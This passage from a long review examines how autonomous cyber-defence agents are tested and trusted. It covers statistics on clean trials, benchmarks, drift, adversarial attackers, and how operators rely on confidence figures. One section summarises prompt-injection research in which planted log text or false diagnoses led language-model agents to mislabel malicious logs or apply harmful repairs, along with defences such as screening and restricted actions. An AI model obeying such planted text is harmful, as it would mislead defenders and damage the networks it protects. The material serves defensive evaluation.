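That conclusion looks optimistic for the fastest attack. The value of s includes detection time, which was 3.2 to 3.8 seconds in the experiment, leaving no time to wait for the next probe. For the slower attack, subtracting detection time from 18 seconds leaves about 14 seconds, close to the Kubernetes default. The design therefore seems practical against an attacker who needs ten minutes, but marginal at best against one who needs a minute.

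The experiment also revealed behaviour that the model leaves out. After detecting an attack technique, the software ignores further uses of it for 60 seconds, so a fast attacker could return unnoticed. The model also uses an average restart time of ten seconds throughout, although repeated restarts took longer. Gijsen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their results preliminary. Every run contained an attack, so the results don't show how often the software would restart a healthy container.

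The software can't stop the attacker for good either, because the clean copy has the same vulnerability as the old one. *Set of ACR development guidelines* (Ali and Fransen, 2025), another TNO publication, requires an autonomous system to learn from outcomes and adjust its strategy, which this software doesn't do between restarts. For testing, this is partly an advantage, since a fixed rule will behave next month as it did in the test.

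### Tests of language-model agents on realistic data

Language-model agents need a different kind of test because much of their work is searching an organisation's records. Companies rarely publish those records, so Engelberg and colleagues built the Open Security Benchmark around fictional companies. The data follow the formats of real products and imitate patterns found in real businesses, such as old passwords and accounts that remain after their owners have left. Each company comes in three sizes, from about 75 to 2,000 employees, with records from eight sources in 44 tables.

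The benchmark has 127 tasks. In 77 of them, the agent needs only one product's records, such as when it looks for access keys more than 90 days old. The other 50 require it to combine records from several sources. For example, to find former employees who can still sign in to Amazon's cloud, it has to match personnel records to cloud accounts, and the database doesn't indicate which columns correspond. The agent can query the database directly or, for some of the sources, use the products' own interfaces.

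Each task has a correct answer fixed in advance, usually a list of people, accounts or settings. Two language models from different companies compare the agent's answer with the correct one and give it 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent attempts each task several times, and its score for the task is the most common mark, or the lower mark if there is a tie. Separate automatic checks show whether the agent consulted the right tables. Each score has a 95% confidence interval and a measure of how closely the two models agree.

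Engelberg and colleagues don't report scores for any model, so a buyer can't yet use the benchmark to judge how good current agents are. The benchmark also covers only assessment. The agent finds and explains a problem but never revokes an account or isolates a machine, and the company's records don't change while it works. The researchers plan to extend the benchmark to repairs and to checking them afterwards.

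The scoring would have to change to count wrongful responses. Suppose an agent lists ten former employees with live accounts. If it misses an eleventh, an account that should be closed stays open. If it includes someone who still works there, acting on the list wrongly locks that person out. A score of 0.5 could reflect either mistake, but only the second is a wrongful response.

Other benchmarks have a similar limit. Engelberg and colleagues describe ExCyTIn-Bench, which rewards step-by-step investigation in a simulated security operations centre, and CyberSOCEval, which uses real threat reports and records of malware behaviour. Both test whether a model understands an attack, which is weak evidence of how well it would respond to one, as Barnes's OpenSec results showed.

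Experience with real systems supports this. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a pilot that used leading models to look for vulnerabilities in public government code. One lesson was that finding flaws wasn't enough, because staff still had to rank the findings, review them and produce patches.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose that a vendor says its agent makes a wrongful response in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, and offers a test with no wrongful responses as proof. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

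(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure raises that number by more than half.

| Claimed rate of wrongful responses | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
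|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | about 30 | about 50 |
| Below 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

These numbers are hard to reach on a realistic network. Each of Nyberg and colleagues' episodes took two hours, plus half an hour for the network to settle, so running 3,000 one after another would take more than ten months. A gym can run 3,000 episodes far more quickly, but the resulting bound applies only to the gym. A sensible compromise is to run the full number in the gym and a smaller number on the range to check that the gym's alerts, failures and delays are realistic.

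The trials must also include healthy machines that look suspicious, such as a server in the middle of an unannounced software migration, because a test made up entirely of attacks on compromised machines provides no evidence about wrongful responses. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), the report of a NATO workshop, suggests that testers generate all the ordinary traffic themselves. They then know that everything else comes from the attacker, and can tell justified alarms from unjustified ones.

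Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. An agent that handles 1,000 false alerts a day would make about one wrongful response every day at that rate. Limiting wrongful responses to one a month requires a rate of 1 in 30,000, and demonstrating that rate takes about 90,000 trials with no wrongful response.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not. They share a network layout, an attack script and a timetable of staff activity, so whatever makes the agent succeed or fail in one run is likely to do the same in the next. Nyberg and colleagues' agents always choose the same action when given the same information. If such an agent faced an identical sequence of events 3,000 times, it would get the same result every time, and the tester would have learned about only one case.

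Most test programmes fall somewhere in between, with several scenarios and many runs of each. Statisticians use a standard approximation for grouped data of this kind:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Here, m is the number of runs per scenario, and r is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always end the same way. Suppose a vendor runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, for 3,000 trials in total. If r is only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. If r is 1, they are equivalent to 30, and the bound is about 10%.

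A buyer can't estimate r from a perfect record, because the results are all the same whatever r is. A cautious buyer should therefore count scenarios rather than runs, unless the vendor has a good reason to treat the runs as separate.

All 40 of TNO's rounds succeeded, but the upper limit this puts on the failure rate depends on how many rounds count as independent trials. A failure here is an attack that the software doesn't detect and clean up. If all 40 rounds are independent, the limit is about 7%. If the two rounds in each run count as one trial, it is 14%. If the ten runs of each attack repeat one another, there are only two trials, and the limit is 78%. The three company sizes in the Open Security Benchmark raise the same issue, because they present the same 127 tasks with different amounts of data.

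Testers can fix this by varying the conditions. Before each episode, Nyberg and colleagues randomly chose the attacker, whether staff were present and which machines were missing. When testing for wrongful responses, it is probably most important to vary legitimate activity, including software updates, backups, new employees and unusual working hours. The mix should also resemble the customer's network, because 3,000 varied trials in a quiet office are weak evidence of how the agent will behave at a busy headquarters. If the developer changes the agent after a failure, the old version's clean trials don't count towards the new version's total.

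### How QinetiQ evaluates agents for British forces

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has sponsored a fuller evaluation process as part of a programme on networks that defend and repair themselves. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes how the company developed the process and tried it on agents that other firms had trained. Separate testing is valuable because a developer who also runs the tests can tune the agent to them.

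QinetiQ explains the principles behind the process's six phases but doesn't name the phases. Evaluators identify the main risks of using the agent, estimate them, gather evidence where uncertainty is greatest, and update the estimates. They repeat this as the developers refine the agent. A poor result is also useful because it shows which risk needs work.

In the demonstration, the agents defended a model of a military communication network with several kinds of user and two kinds of attacker. QinetiQ scored them by how well the users could still achieve their mission objectives, which means more to a commander than a count of compromised machines. Each comparison in the evaluation addresses a different uncertainty:

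| Comparison | What the evaluators learn |
|---|---|
| No attack and no agent | How well missions go on an ordinary day |
| Attack without the agent | How much harm the attack does |
| Attack with the agent | How much of that harm the agent prevents or repairs |
| Agent without an attack | How much the agent disrupts normal work |
| The same agent in different scenarios | Whether the results depend on one particular set-up |

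Most gym studies lack the fourth comparison, in which the agent runs with no attack. Suppose units complete 98% of their supply requests on a quiet day, 60% under attack, 90% under attack with the agent running, and 95% on a quiet day with the agent running. The agent then raises the completion rate by 30 percentage points during attacks but lowers it by 3 on quiet days, a loss that a test without quiet days would miss. By the same formula as the response threshold, leaving the agent on is worthwhile only if the network is under attack more than 3/33, or about 9%, of the time.

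QinetiQ first compared the agents in a simulator called PrimAITE, then moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment that runs on virtual machines and physical equipment. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that this move had "some success" after considerable engineering work. QinetiQ found that differences in setup between the two environments affected the agent, and that more varied training could make future agents more robust. Its account describes the method but gives no scores, so outsiders can't judge how well the agent performed.

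Language-model agents may be hard to test even with a process like this one. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that both established and newer military test methods rely on assumptions about behaviour that such agents weaken by design. Evaluators can look for each way an agent might go wrong when it chooses among a dozen commands, but not when it writes its own, because the possible errors are then unlimited. Evaluators also need a pass mark for either kind of agent, and in 2025 QinetiQ still listed frameworks for accepting agents into service among the work to be done.

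## How change and hostile interference weaken measured confidence

Drift is change in a network or in attackers' behaviour that makes earlier measurements of an agent less reliable. It can reduce the agent's accuracy, sometimes quickly, even if the software stays the same. Khanna and colleagues' threshold for closing harmless detections, for example, missed its target in the first week after they set it. Attackers can also deliberately reduce accuracy by feeding the agent misleading evidence.

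### Three forms of drift

When staff install software, add machines or work unusual hours, harmless activity looks different from the training examples, which tends to raise the false-alarm rate. A new network layout alone can cause problems for response agents. Dudman and Bull (2025) point out in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* that many agents that successfully defend a simulated network would need retraining for one of a different shape or size.

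Attackers also change their malware, which lowers the detection rate. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) attributes most drift in malware detection to such changes, as developers add functions, disguise the code or adapt it to new environments. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), abrupt changes are the easiest to detect, while gradual and recurring ones require more elaborate methods. Miles (2024), in *AI vs. AI*, adds that military agents are more likely to face new techniques, and that poor connections and safety rules may prevent engineers from retraining them in the field.

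The base rate, or share of attacks, changes during a campaign, when an attacker compromises many machines in a short time. This change can occur even if each attack looks the same as before. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, calls it label shift.

### A tenfold rise in the base rate

Suppose a campaign raises the number of compromised machines on the supply server's network from 10 to 100 out of 10,000. The detector still flags 90% of compromised machines and 1% of healthy ones. The table shows how precision changes in this case, and how it changes if the other two forms of drift occur at the same time.

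| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| Campaign, same error rates | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Campaign, detection rate falls to 50% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Campaign, false-alarm rate rises to 3% | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| Campaign, both error rates get worse | 50 | 297 | 14% |

A score calibrated before the campaign still gives the supply server an 8% chance of compromise, but the correct figure is 48% if the error rates haven't changed. On an ordinary night with nobody available to review the alert, the threshold for isolation is 10%, so the agent would leave the server connected when it should isolate it.

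An engineer who knows the new base rate can correct the score without retraining anything:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The base-rate odds rise about tenfold, from 1:999 to 1:99. The odds that the alarm is correct rise by the same factor, from about 1:11 to about 10:11, which is a probability of 48%.

The error reverses when the campaign ends. Suppose engineers recalibrated during the campaign, when two independent alarms meant a 99% chance of compromise. Once the base rate has fallen back, two alarms mean an 89% chance. Immediate isolation of a server vital to an operation requires 97%, so a system using the outdated score would be allowed to isolate the server when a person should have checked first.

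Analysts can't infer the base rate from the number of alarms alone. The campaign produces 189 alarms if the error rates stay the same, but a software migration that raised the false-alarm rate to 1.8%, with only 10 machines compromised, would also produce about 189. Precision would then be 5% instead of 48%. To find out which has happened, analysts have to investigate some of the alarms. Twenty chosen at random would usually be enough, because nine or ten would be real in a campaign and about one in a migration.

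### Withholding judgement on unfamiliar inputs

The surest way to detect drift is to compare the agent's verdicts with the truth, but analysts need time to establish it. Many methods therefore examine only the inputs and withhold a verdict when an input differs too much from the training data.

Most of this work comes from malware research. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) reports that an early study, TESSERACT, showed researchers were overstating the accuracy of Android malware detectors by testing them on unrealistic mixtures of files and ignoring the order in which the files had appeared. Transcend (2017) and its successor Transcendent (2022) used ideas from conformal prediction to withhold doubtful verdicts. CADE (2021) trained a neural network to place similar files close together, then measured how far a new file lay from the centre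 of each class.

Transcendent scores a new file by comparing how well it and known files fit each class. Suppose 60% of known harmless files fit the harmless class no better than the new file does, and only 10% of known malware fits the malware class no better than the new file does. If the detector classifies the file as harmless, its score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54. If the two shares were 2% and 1%, the file would fit neither class well, and the score would be about 0.02. Files with the lowest scores go to an analyst.

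*DRMD* (2025) describes a detector that can set a file aside unclassified as soon as it arrives, whereas earlier methods set files aside at the end of each month. Engineers then retrain the detector on the files it set aside.

These methods can themselves be deceived. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) assumes that an analyst inspects the 500 least familiar files, so disguised malware must pass as harmless and also stay off that list. On a collection of Windows files, modest changes got about 78% of the malware past the classifier alone, and the largest changes got all of it past. CADE made large changes less useful to an attacker, because heavily altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data. Transcendent gave less protection against large changes because it measures distance from the boundary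 between the classes, so a very strange file can count as typical if it lies far enough on the harmless side.

Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built a monitor for a response agent in the CAGE 2 gym. They recorded 10,000 episodes against each of two scripted attackers, noting which observation followed each combination of observation and action. The monitor flagged any sequence that never occurred in those recordings. Against these two attackers, it raised a flag in 1.5% of Meander episodes and 0.1% of B-line episodes. When the attacker switched strategy partway through, the monitor flagged the change at the next step.

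The results depended heavily on the threshold, though. When the researchers also flagged sequences with a recorded probability below 1 in 100,000, the monitor flagged all 1,000 Meander episodes and 782 of the 1,000 B-line episodes. One rare event is enough to flag an episode, and 100 steps nearly always contain one. The agent also responded to each flag by restoring the affected machine. This worked in the gym, but on a real network it would restore machines unnecessarily whenever an event was unfamiliar but harmless. Samaddar and colleagues say such cases should go to human experts, which seems the better design.

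### Provoking the defence into harming its own network

An attacker who knows that a defence responds automatically can try to make harmless activity look hostile. The attacker can stop supply requests without breaking into the supply server, because a convincing false alert is enough to make the agent disconnect it. Quick rollback limits the damage from one false alert but not from a steady stream of them.

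In *The Art of Digital Deception*, Meijer (2024) studied how an attacker can exploit patterns in a response agent's behaviour. Meijer trained a defender in CAGE 2, froze its policy, and then trained an attacker to beat that defender. Each row of the table covers 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

| Attacker | Operational server never disrupted | Attacker gained full control of the server | Defender's average reward |
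|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Meander | 100% | 0% | −27.5 |
| B-line | 99.7% | 0.5% | −23.4 |
| Trained against this defender | 59.4% | 99.7% | −119.3 |

The defender had no failures in 1,000 episodes against Meander, which would support a claimed failure rate below 0.3%, but only for attackers that behave like Meander. Against the trained attacker, the failure rate was about 41%, and it rose to about 51% when episodes lasted 150 steps.

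The trained attacker partly succeeded by re-attacking less important computers, which diverted the defender from the route to the server. In earlier versions, the attacker kept retaking one machine while the defender kept restoring it. Meijer compared this to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable. The machine was compromised each time, so the defender's responses were not wrongful, but the machine's users would still have lost service. Meijer had to increase the attacker's reward for disrupting the operational server to break this loop.

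A real attacker would need to practise against the same agent, which limits how far the result applies. But if the agent is a commercial product, a well-funded attacker can probably buy a copy. Retraining the defender against this attacker wouldn't remove the threat, since an opponent can train a new attacker.

In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) try to prevent overreaction by training one policy to look for threats and a more conservative one to challenge its proposals. Strong disagreement between the two is a reason to involve a person. The system must also gather certain evidence before taking disruptive action. On recorded traffic from internet-connected devices, it flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier systems.

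That is a large improvement, but the reported precision of 0.997 depends on how common attacks were in the test data. Together with the detection rate of 0.961, it implies that about 86% of the test cases were attacks. On a network where one machine in a thousand is compromised, the same error rates would give a precision of about 5%.

### Corrupting what the agent reads

Attackers can also tamper with the agent's information. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) showed that an attacker could manipulate a network-defence agent by interfering with its training. Language models have made tampering easier, because they read logs as text, and outsiders write some of that text. A web server, for example, records parts of every request, so an attacker can put instructions or false explanations in the logs, a form of prompt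 injection.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested how text planted in synthetic logs affects GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, when it classifies the logs, summarises them or recommends a response. Across four kinds of planted text, the attacks succeeded an average of 26.6% of the time with no defence. The best defence on average, which restricted the model to a few fixed answers, lowered this to 11.8%. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification, but false claims of authority made the undefended model label 68% of malicious logs harmless. Marking the log text as untrusted cut that figure to 15%, while restricting the answers cut it only to 33%.

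Pandey and Bhujang also compared the model with a simple simulation based on earlier research. The simulation predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92% of the time in a task where they never succeeded. A buyer should therefore test the model itself, and test it again after each update.

False explanations seem to be more dangerous than injected orders. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer services. The attacker had no internal access to the system, but could cause errors that left a false diagnosis and a harmful "repair" in its records. The agents chose the harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Ten standard prompt-injection texts, tested on the configuration that had been easiest to deceive, never worked. Newer models may do better, but the more capable combination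 of agent and model in the study still failed in 82% of trials.

Their countermeasure removes text supplied by outsiders before the agent reads the records. They report that this blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work, since diagnosing a fault seldom requires such text. Security agents may need it more, because the text an attacker sent is often the evidence of the attack.

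*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) combines screening with limits on what the agent can do. A language model first checks each log entry for planted instructions. This check raised detection from 25.0% to 94.5% of 200 hostile examples and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines, but the median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. A faster version took 0.18 seconds but detected only 58%. Most of the 200 examples came from general collections of harmful requests. Pasquini and colleagues' false diagnoses consistently got past three existing injection detectors, so the 94.5% detection rate may not hold for those diagnoses.

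The limits on action apply whether or not the attack is recognised. The model can choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling an account, and separate software writes the command and checks that the target has the right format. In a live test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. One named an invalid target, which the checks would have rejected. In four others, the model chose to block an address when it should have disabled an account. The limits keep an attacker from making the agent run arbitrary commands, but they would not stop an attacker from provoking a wrongful response, such as blocking a healthy supply server, whose address also has the right format.

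### Evidence that does not depend on the agent

A confidence score can't show whether the evidence behind it is genuine. If an intruder removes every trace from the supply server's logs, the agent sees the same records it would see from a healthy server and has no basis for a different score. Good calibration on past cases doesn't help if nobody had tampered with those cases. Asking the model to check its answer or repeat the investigation doesn't help either, because it reads the same records each time. Zhang and colleagues' two policies have the same weakness if both receive the same false data.

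Separate sensors help if an attacker can't influence them all in the same way. The supply server's own logs and the traffic counts from a network switch are a reasonable pair, but two programs that read the same log are not. Before the campaign, two independent alarms mean an 89% chance of compromise. If an attacker can trigger both alarms on just 10 of the 9,990 healthy machines, about 8 compromised machines and 11 healthy ones will have two alarms. The true probability then drops to 42%, while the agent's score stays at 89%.

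Staff can test the agent on the live network by planting cases whose correct answers they already know. These include harmless imitations of attacks, staged on spare machines, and legitimate activity that looks suspicious. An agent that normally detects 90% of staged attacks will miss about 5 in 50, and would miss 11 or more by chance less than 1% of the time. The method works only if the agent can't recognise the cases as tests, and it can't show how the agent handles techniques that the staff don't know.

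Capping how often an agent can act limits the harm it can do, even when all the evidence is false. Koutidis and colleagues cap the number of actions in each cycle and impose a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again. If an agent may isolate at most five ordinary servers an hour, and each wrongful isolation does 20 points of harm, wrongful isolations can do at most 100 points of harm an hour.

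If an agent limits how many alerts it acts on, an attacker can use up that limit with false alerts and then begin the real attack. Gijsen and colleagues describe a similar problem in their self-healing software, which they call the suppression dilemma. Without suppression, the defence can overreact endlessly, but suppressing its responses gives the attacker a period in which it does not react. They doubt that any one setting suits every application and attack. The agent should therefore call a person when it reaches its limit, rather than silently ignore further alerts.

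### When to suspend an agent's authority

The response threshold is a natural pass mark for the agent's recent accuracy. On an ordinary night, the threshold for isolating the supply server without asking an available reviewer was 50%, so the agent should lose the authority to isolate such servers without asking if fewer than half of its recent isolations were correct. A fall from 90% to 70% doesn't by itself justify suspending that authority, though someone should find out the cause. For a server vital to an operation, the threshold is 97%, so 70% is far too low.

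Small samples make the agent's measured precision uncertain, so a cautious operator should require evidence that it is still above the threshold. If analysts check 20 recent isolations and find that 16 were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the precision is about 56% to 94%, and the agent can keep its authority over ordinary servers. If 14 were correct, the interval is about 46% to 88%, and the agent should ask before acting until further checks resolve the uncertainty. Even 20 correct isolations out of 20 aren't enough for the vital server, because by the 3/n rule it takes about 100 in a row to show a precision above 97%.

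Some signals call for suspension without waiting for statistics:

| Signal | Sensible restriction |
|---|---|
| Separate sensors disagree about a machine | Ask before acting on that machine |
| Unfamiliar inputs become much more common than in testing | Ask before any disruptive action |
| The agent reaches its rate limit | Pause that type of action and call a person |
| Results on planted cases fall clearly below the tested level | Ask before each action of the type affected |
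| Someone has altered the agent's instructions, software or data sources | Monitor and log only |

Gijsen and colleagues want the supervisor to be able to instantly switch an agent to "monitor and log only" and to restore an approved configuration. They also found that the parts of their software that carry alerts and trigger restarts need their own access controls, or an attacker could take over the defence. If that happened, an off switch controlled by the agent's own software would be useless.

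Operators will have to work out much of this themselves. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how to validate AI agents, concludes that most research on monitoring offers separate safeguards without connecting them to the original requirements and test results. Operators also need to test the suspension rules against an adversary, because an attacker could provoke a few wrongful responses to get the agent switched off before the real attack. The agent should therefore usually remain able to take mild, easily reversed actions, such as blocking a single outside address, while people take over decisions to isolate machines, unless someone has tampered with the agent.

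## How operators read and use a confidence figure

When an agent lacks the authority to act, an operator decides whether to follow its recommendation, and the confidence figure matters only through its effect on that decision. The operator may misread the figure, ignore it, or accept it without looking further, so even a well-calibrated figure can lead to bad decisions.

### Reliance and trust

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The idea comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, particularly a 2004 article by Lee and See. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) treat it as the key to productive work between people and AI.

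Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong. Mosier, Skitka and other researchers studied it in the 1990s as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that it produces two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by isolating a healthy supply server on the agent's advice, and an error of omission by overlooking a compromised server because the agent raised no alert.

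Under-reliance means rejecting the system when it is right. One cause is algorithm aversion, a preference for one's own judgement even when the software has a better record. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

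Researchers measure over-reliance in different ways. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts how often people switch to wrong advice after first disagreeing with it. *From Text to Trust* (2025) counts every final decision that matches wrong advice. Suppose an agent gives wrong advice in 100 cases. An analyst would have made the same mistake alone in 40 of them, and switches to the agent's wrong answer in 15 of the other 60. Over-reliance is 25% (15 of 60) by the first measure and 55% (55 of 100) by the second.

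People's stated trust in AI doesn't show whether they would reject a wrong recommendation. An analyst can distrust an agent and still approve everything it proposes because the queue is long. Stated trust does affect whether a force adopts a system at all. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, argue that trust depends on training, leadership and organisation as well as on the technology's performance. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, examined what shapes trust in AI among US military personnel.

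### What analysts do with an agent's verdict

The best evidence from working analysts is Microsoft's randomised trial of its own phishing triage agent, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In the trial, 167 professional analysts each classified 25 emails, five of them malicious, that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of the analysts, 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdict and a short explanation for each email, and knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that an agent was involved.

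The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue: a harmless email labelled malicious and a malicious one labelled harmless.

| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Analysts with the agent | Analysts without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Analysts who reached the same verdict | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Analysts who reached the same verdict | 86% | 65% |
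| "Malicious", wrong | Analysts who made the same mistake | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Analysts who made the same mistake | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the two "not malicious" rows are statistically significant. Analysts with the agent spent 53% longer on malicious emails than analysts without it, and Bono concludes that they weren't accepting its "malicious" verdicts without checking them. They were much less careful with emails the agent had called harmless, and nearly half let the planted malicious one through.

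At these rates, analysts with the agent caught about 4.1 of the five malicious emails, the same as analysts without it, but raised about 3 false alarms per queue instead of 7. So the agent prevented a lot of wasted effort, but over-reliance cancelled out the gain in detection. Analysts also under-relied on the agent. Its own verdicts were right for 23 of the 25 emails, but analysts who could see them got about 21 right.

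Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it considers harmless, since analysts mostly agree with it. With the planted errors, this would reduce the number of malicious emails caught per queue from about 4.1 to 3.5. Checking the emails marked harmless takes around 36 minutes per queue, so finding each extra malicious email takes more than an hour of an analyst's time, compared with about four minutes for each one found among the flagged emails. (Bono's table labels the times as seconds per email, but they make sense only as minutes.) Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed email can do.

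### Adding a confidence figure or an explanation

Bono's analysts knew the agent's general accuracy but saw no separate figure for each email. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of presenting a recommendation on each alert. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display.

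| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The third display might show the analyst that the alert would have a lower priority if the address were not on a list of known threats. This display made people think harder but took more time and effort. When shown only the confidence bar, 42% of participants said they glanced at it and rarely inspected the details. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically.

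The experiment was small, with only 96 decisions behind each percentage. Everyone saw some form of confidence figure or explanation, so the results can't show whether the bar was better than showing neither. Rajhans also doesn't report how often people accepted wrong advice. A score labelled "trust calibration" rose from 54 to 78 across the displays, but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. A higher score means that people reported more trust, not that they trusted the system only when it was right.

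Studies outside security come closer to comparing the effects of showing people a confidence figure, an explanation or neither. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation hadn't improved their accuracy. They knew the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by always copying it. The reported statistics imply only 27 participants, but larger studies had similar results. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right.

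*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. The three groups were equally confident in their decisions and reported similar reliance on the AI. People rated their own confidence slightly higher when the AI displayed high certainty (about 5.9 out of 7) than when it displayed low certainty (about 5.6). According to the literature review in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helps people adjust their trust but isn't enough by itself to improve the decisions they make with the AI.

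Explanations seem to help more when they point to something a person can check. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw only the evidence the AI had gathered, without its judgement, did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Displays that included its judgement caused over-reliance. For the supply server, the equivalent would be to show the operator the new outside address, the account involved and the maintenance schedule before showing the agent's verdict.

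In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people handled 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. People given one form of assistance adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. A response threshold similarly sends people the cases where the agent's opinion is least reliable, so there is a good argument for withholding that opinion at first.

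### Soldiers may err in either direction

Kahn and colleagues gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point a target-identification task. The cadets made a first judgement, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely as the general public to accept mistaken advice, and more likely to check the tool's confidence indicators.

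Training is a plausible reason, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The 702 members of the public came from a survey described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). That survey ran at least two years before the cadets took part, and many people gained experience with chatbots in between.

An Israeli study found the opposite problem. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which describes two experiments with 2,015 military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. Participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, but explanations reduced this distrust. Greater acceptance helps only if the advice is good, and the abstract doesn't give the rate at which participants accepted wrong advice. Neither experiment involved cyber defence, but together they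 suggest that an operator might approve the isolation of a laptop too readily and resist the isolation of a vital server even when the agent is right.

### What a bare percentage leaves out

Suppose the supply server's operator sees "Isolate: 87%". The figure could be the chance that the server is compromised, the chance that isolation will work or a measure of the agent's past record. The screen doesn't show which, and each meaning calls for a different decision.

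In the opinion piece *Military AI*, Oktenli points out that a confidence figure of 87% is meaningful within the range of situations used to validate a system but means almost nothing outside it, even though it looks the same on the screen. Oktenli wants every figure to be shown with the conditions under which it is valid, and wants the system's authority to shrink automatically when a case falls outside them.

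A more useful display for a single alarm might read: "About 8% likely to be compromised. Of the last 109 alerts like this, 9 were real. Nearly all came from office computers. This figure does not cover whether isolation would work." It takes a few seconds longer to read, but the operator can see what the number refers to and why it might be wrong for a supply server.

Oktenli doubts that people can be trained to correct for a confidence figure whose meaning changes with context. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to correct a figure that is consistently wrong. Their 200 online participants saw an AI's confidence in its answer to a simple visual task, judged whether the answer was right, and got immediate feedback. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten of 50 trials to 87% in the last ten. When the scale was reversed, so that high confidence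 meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants never really learned the pattern.

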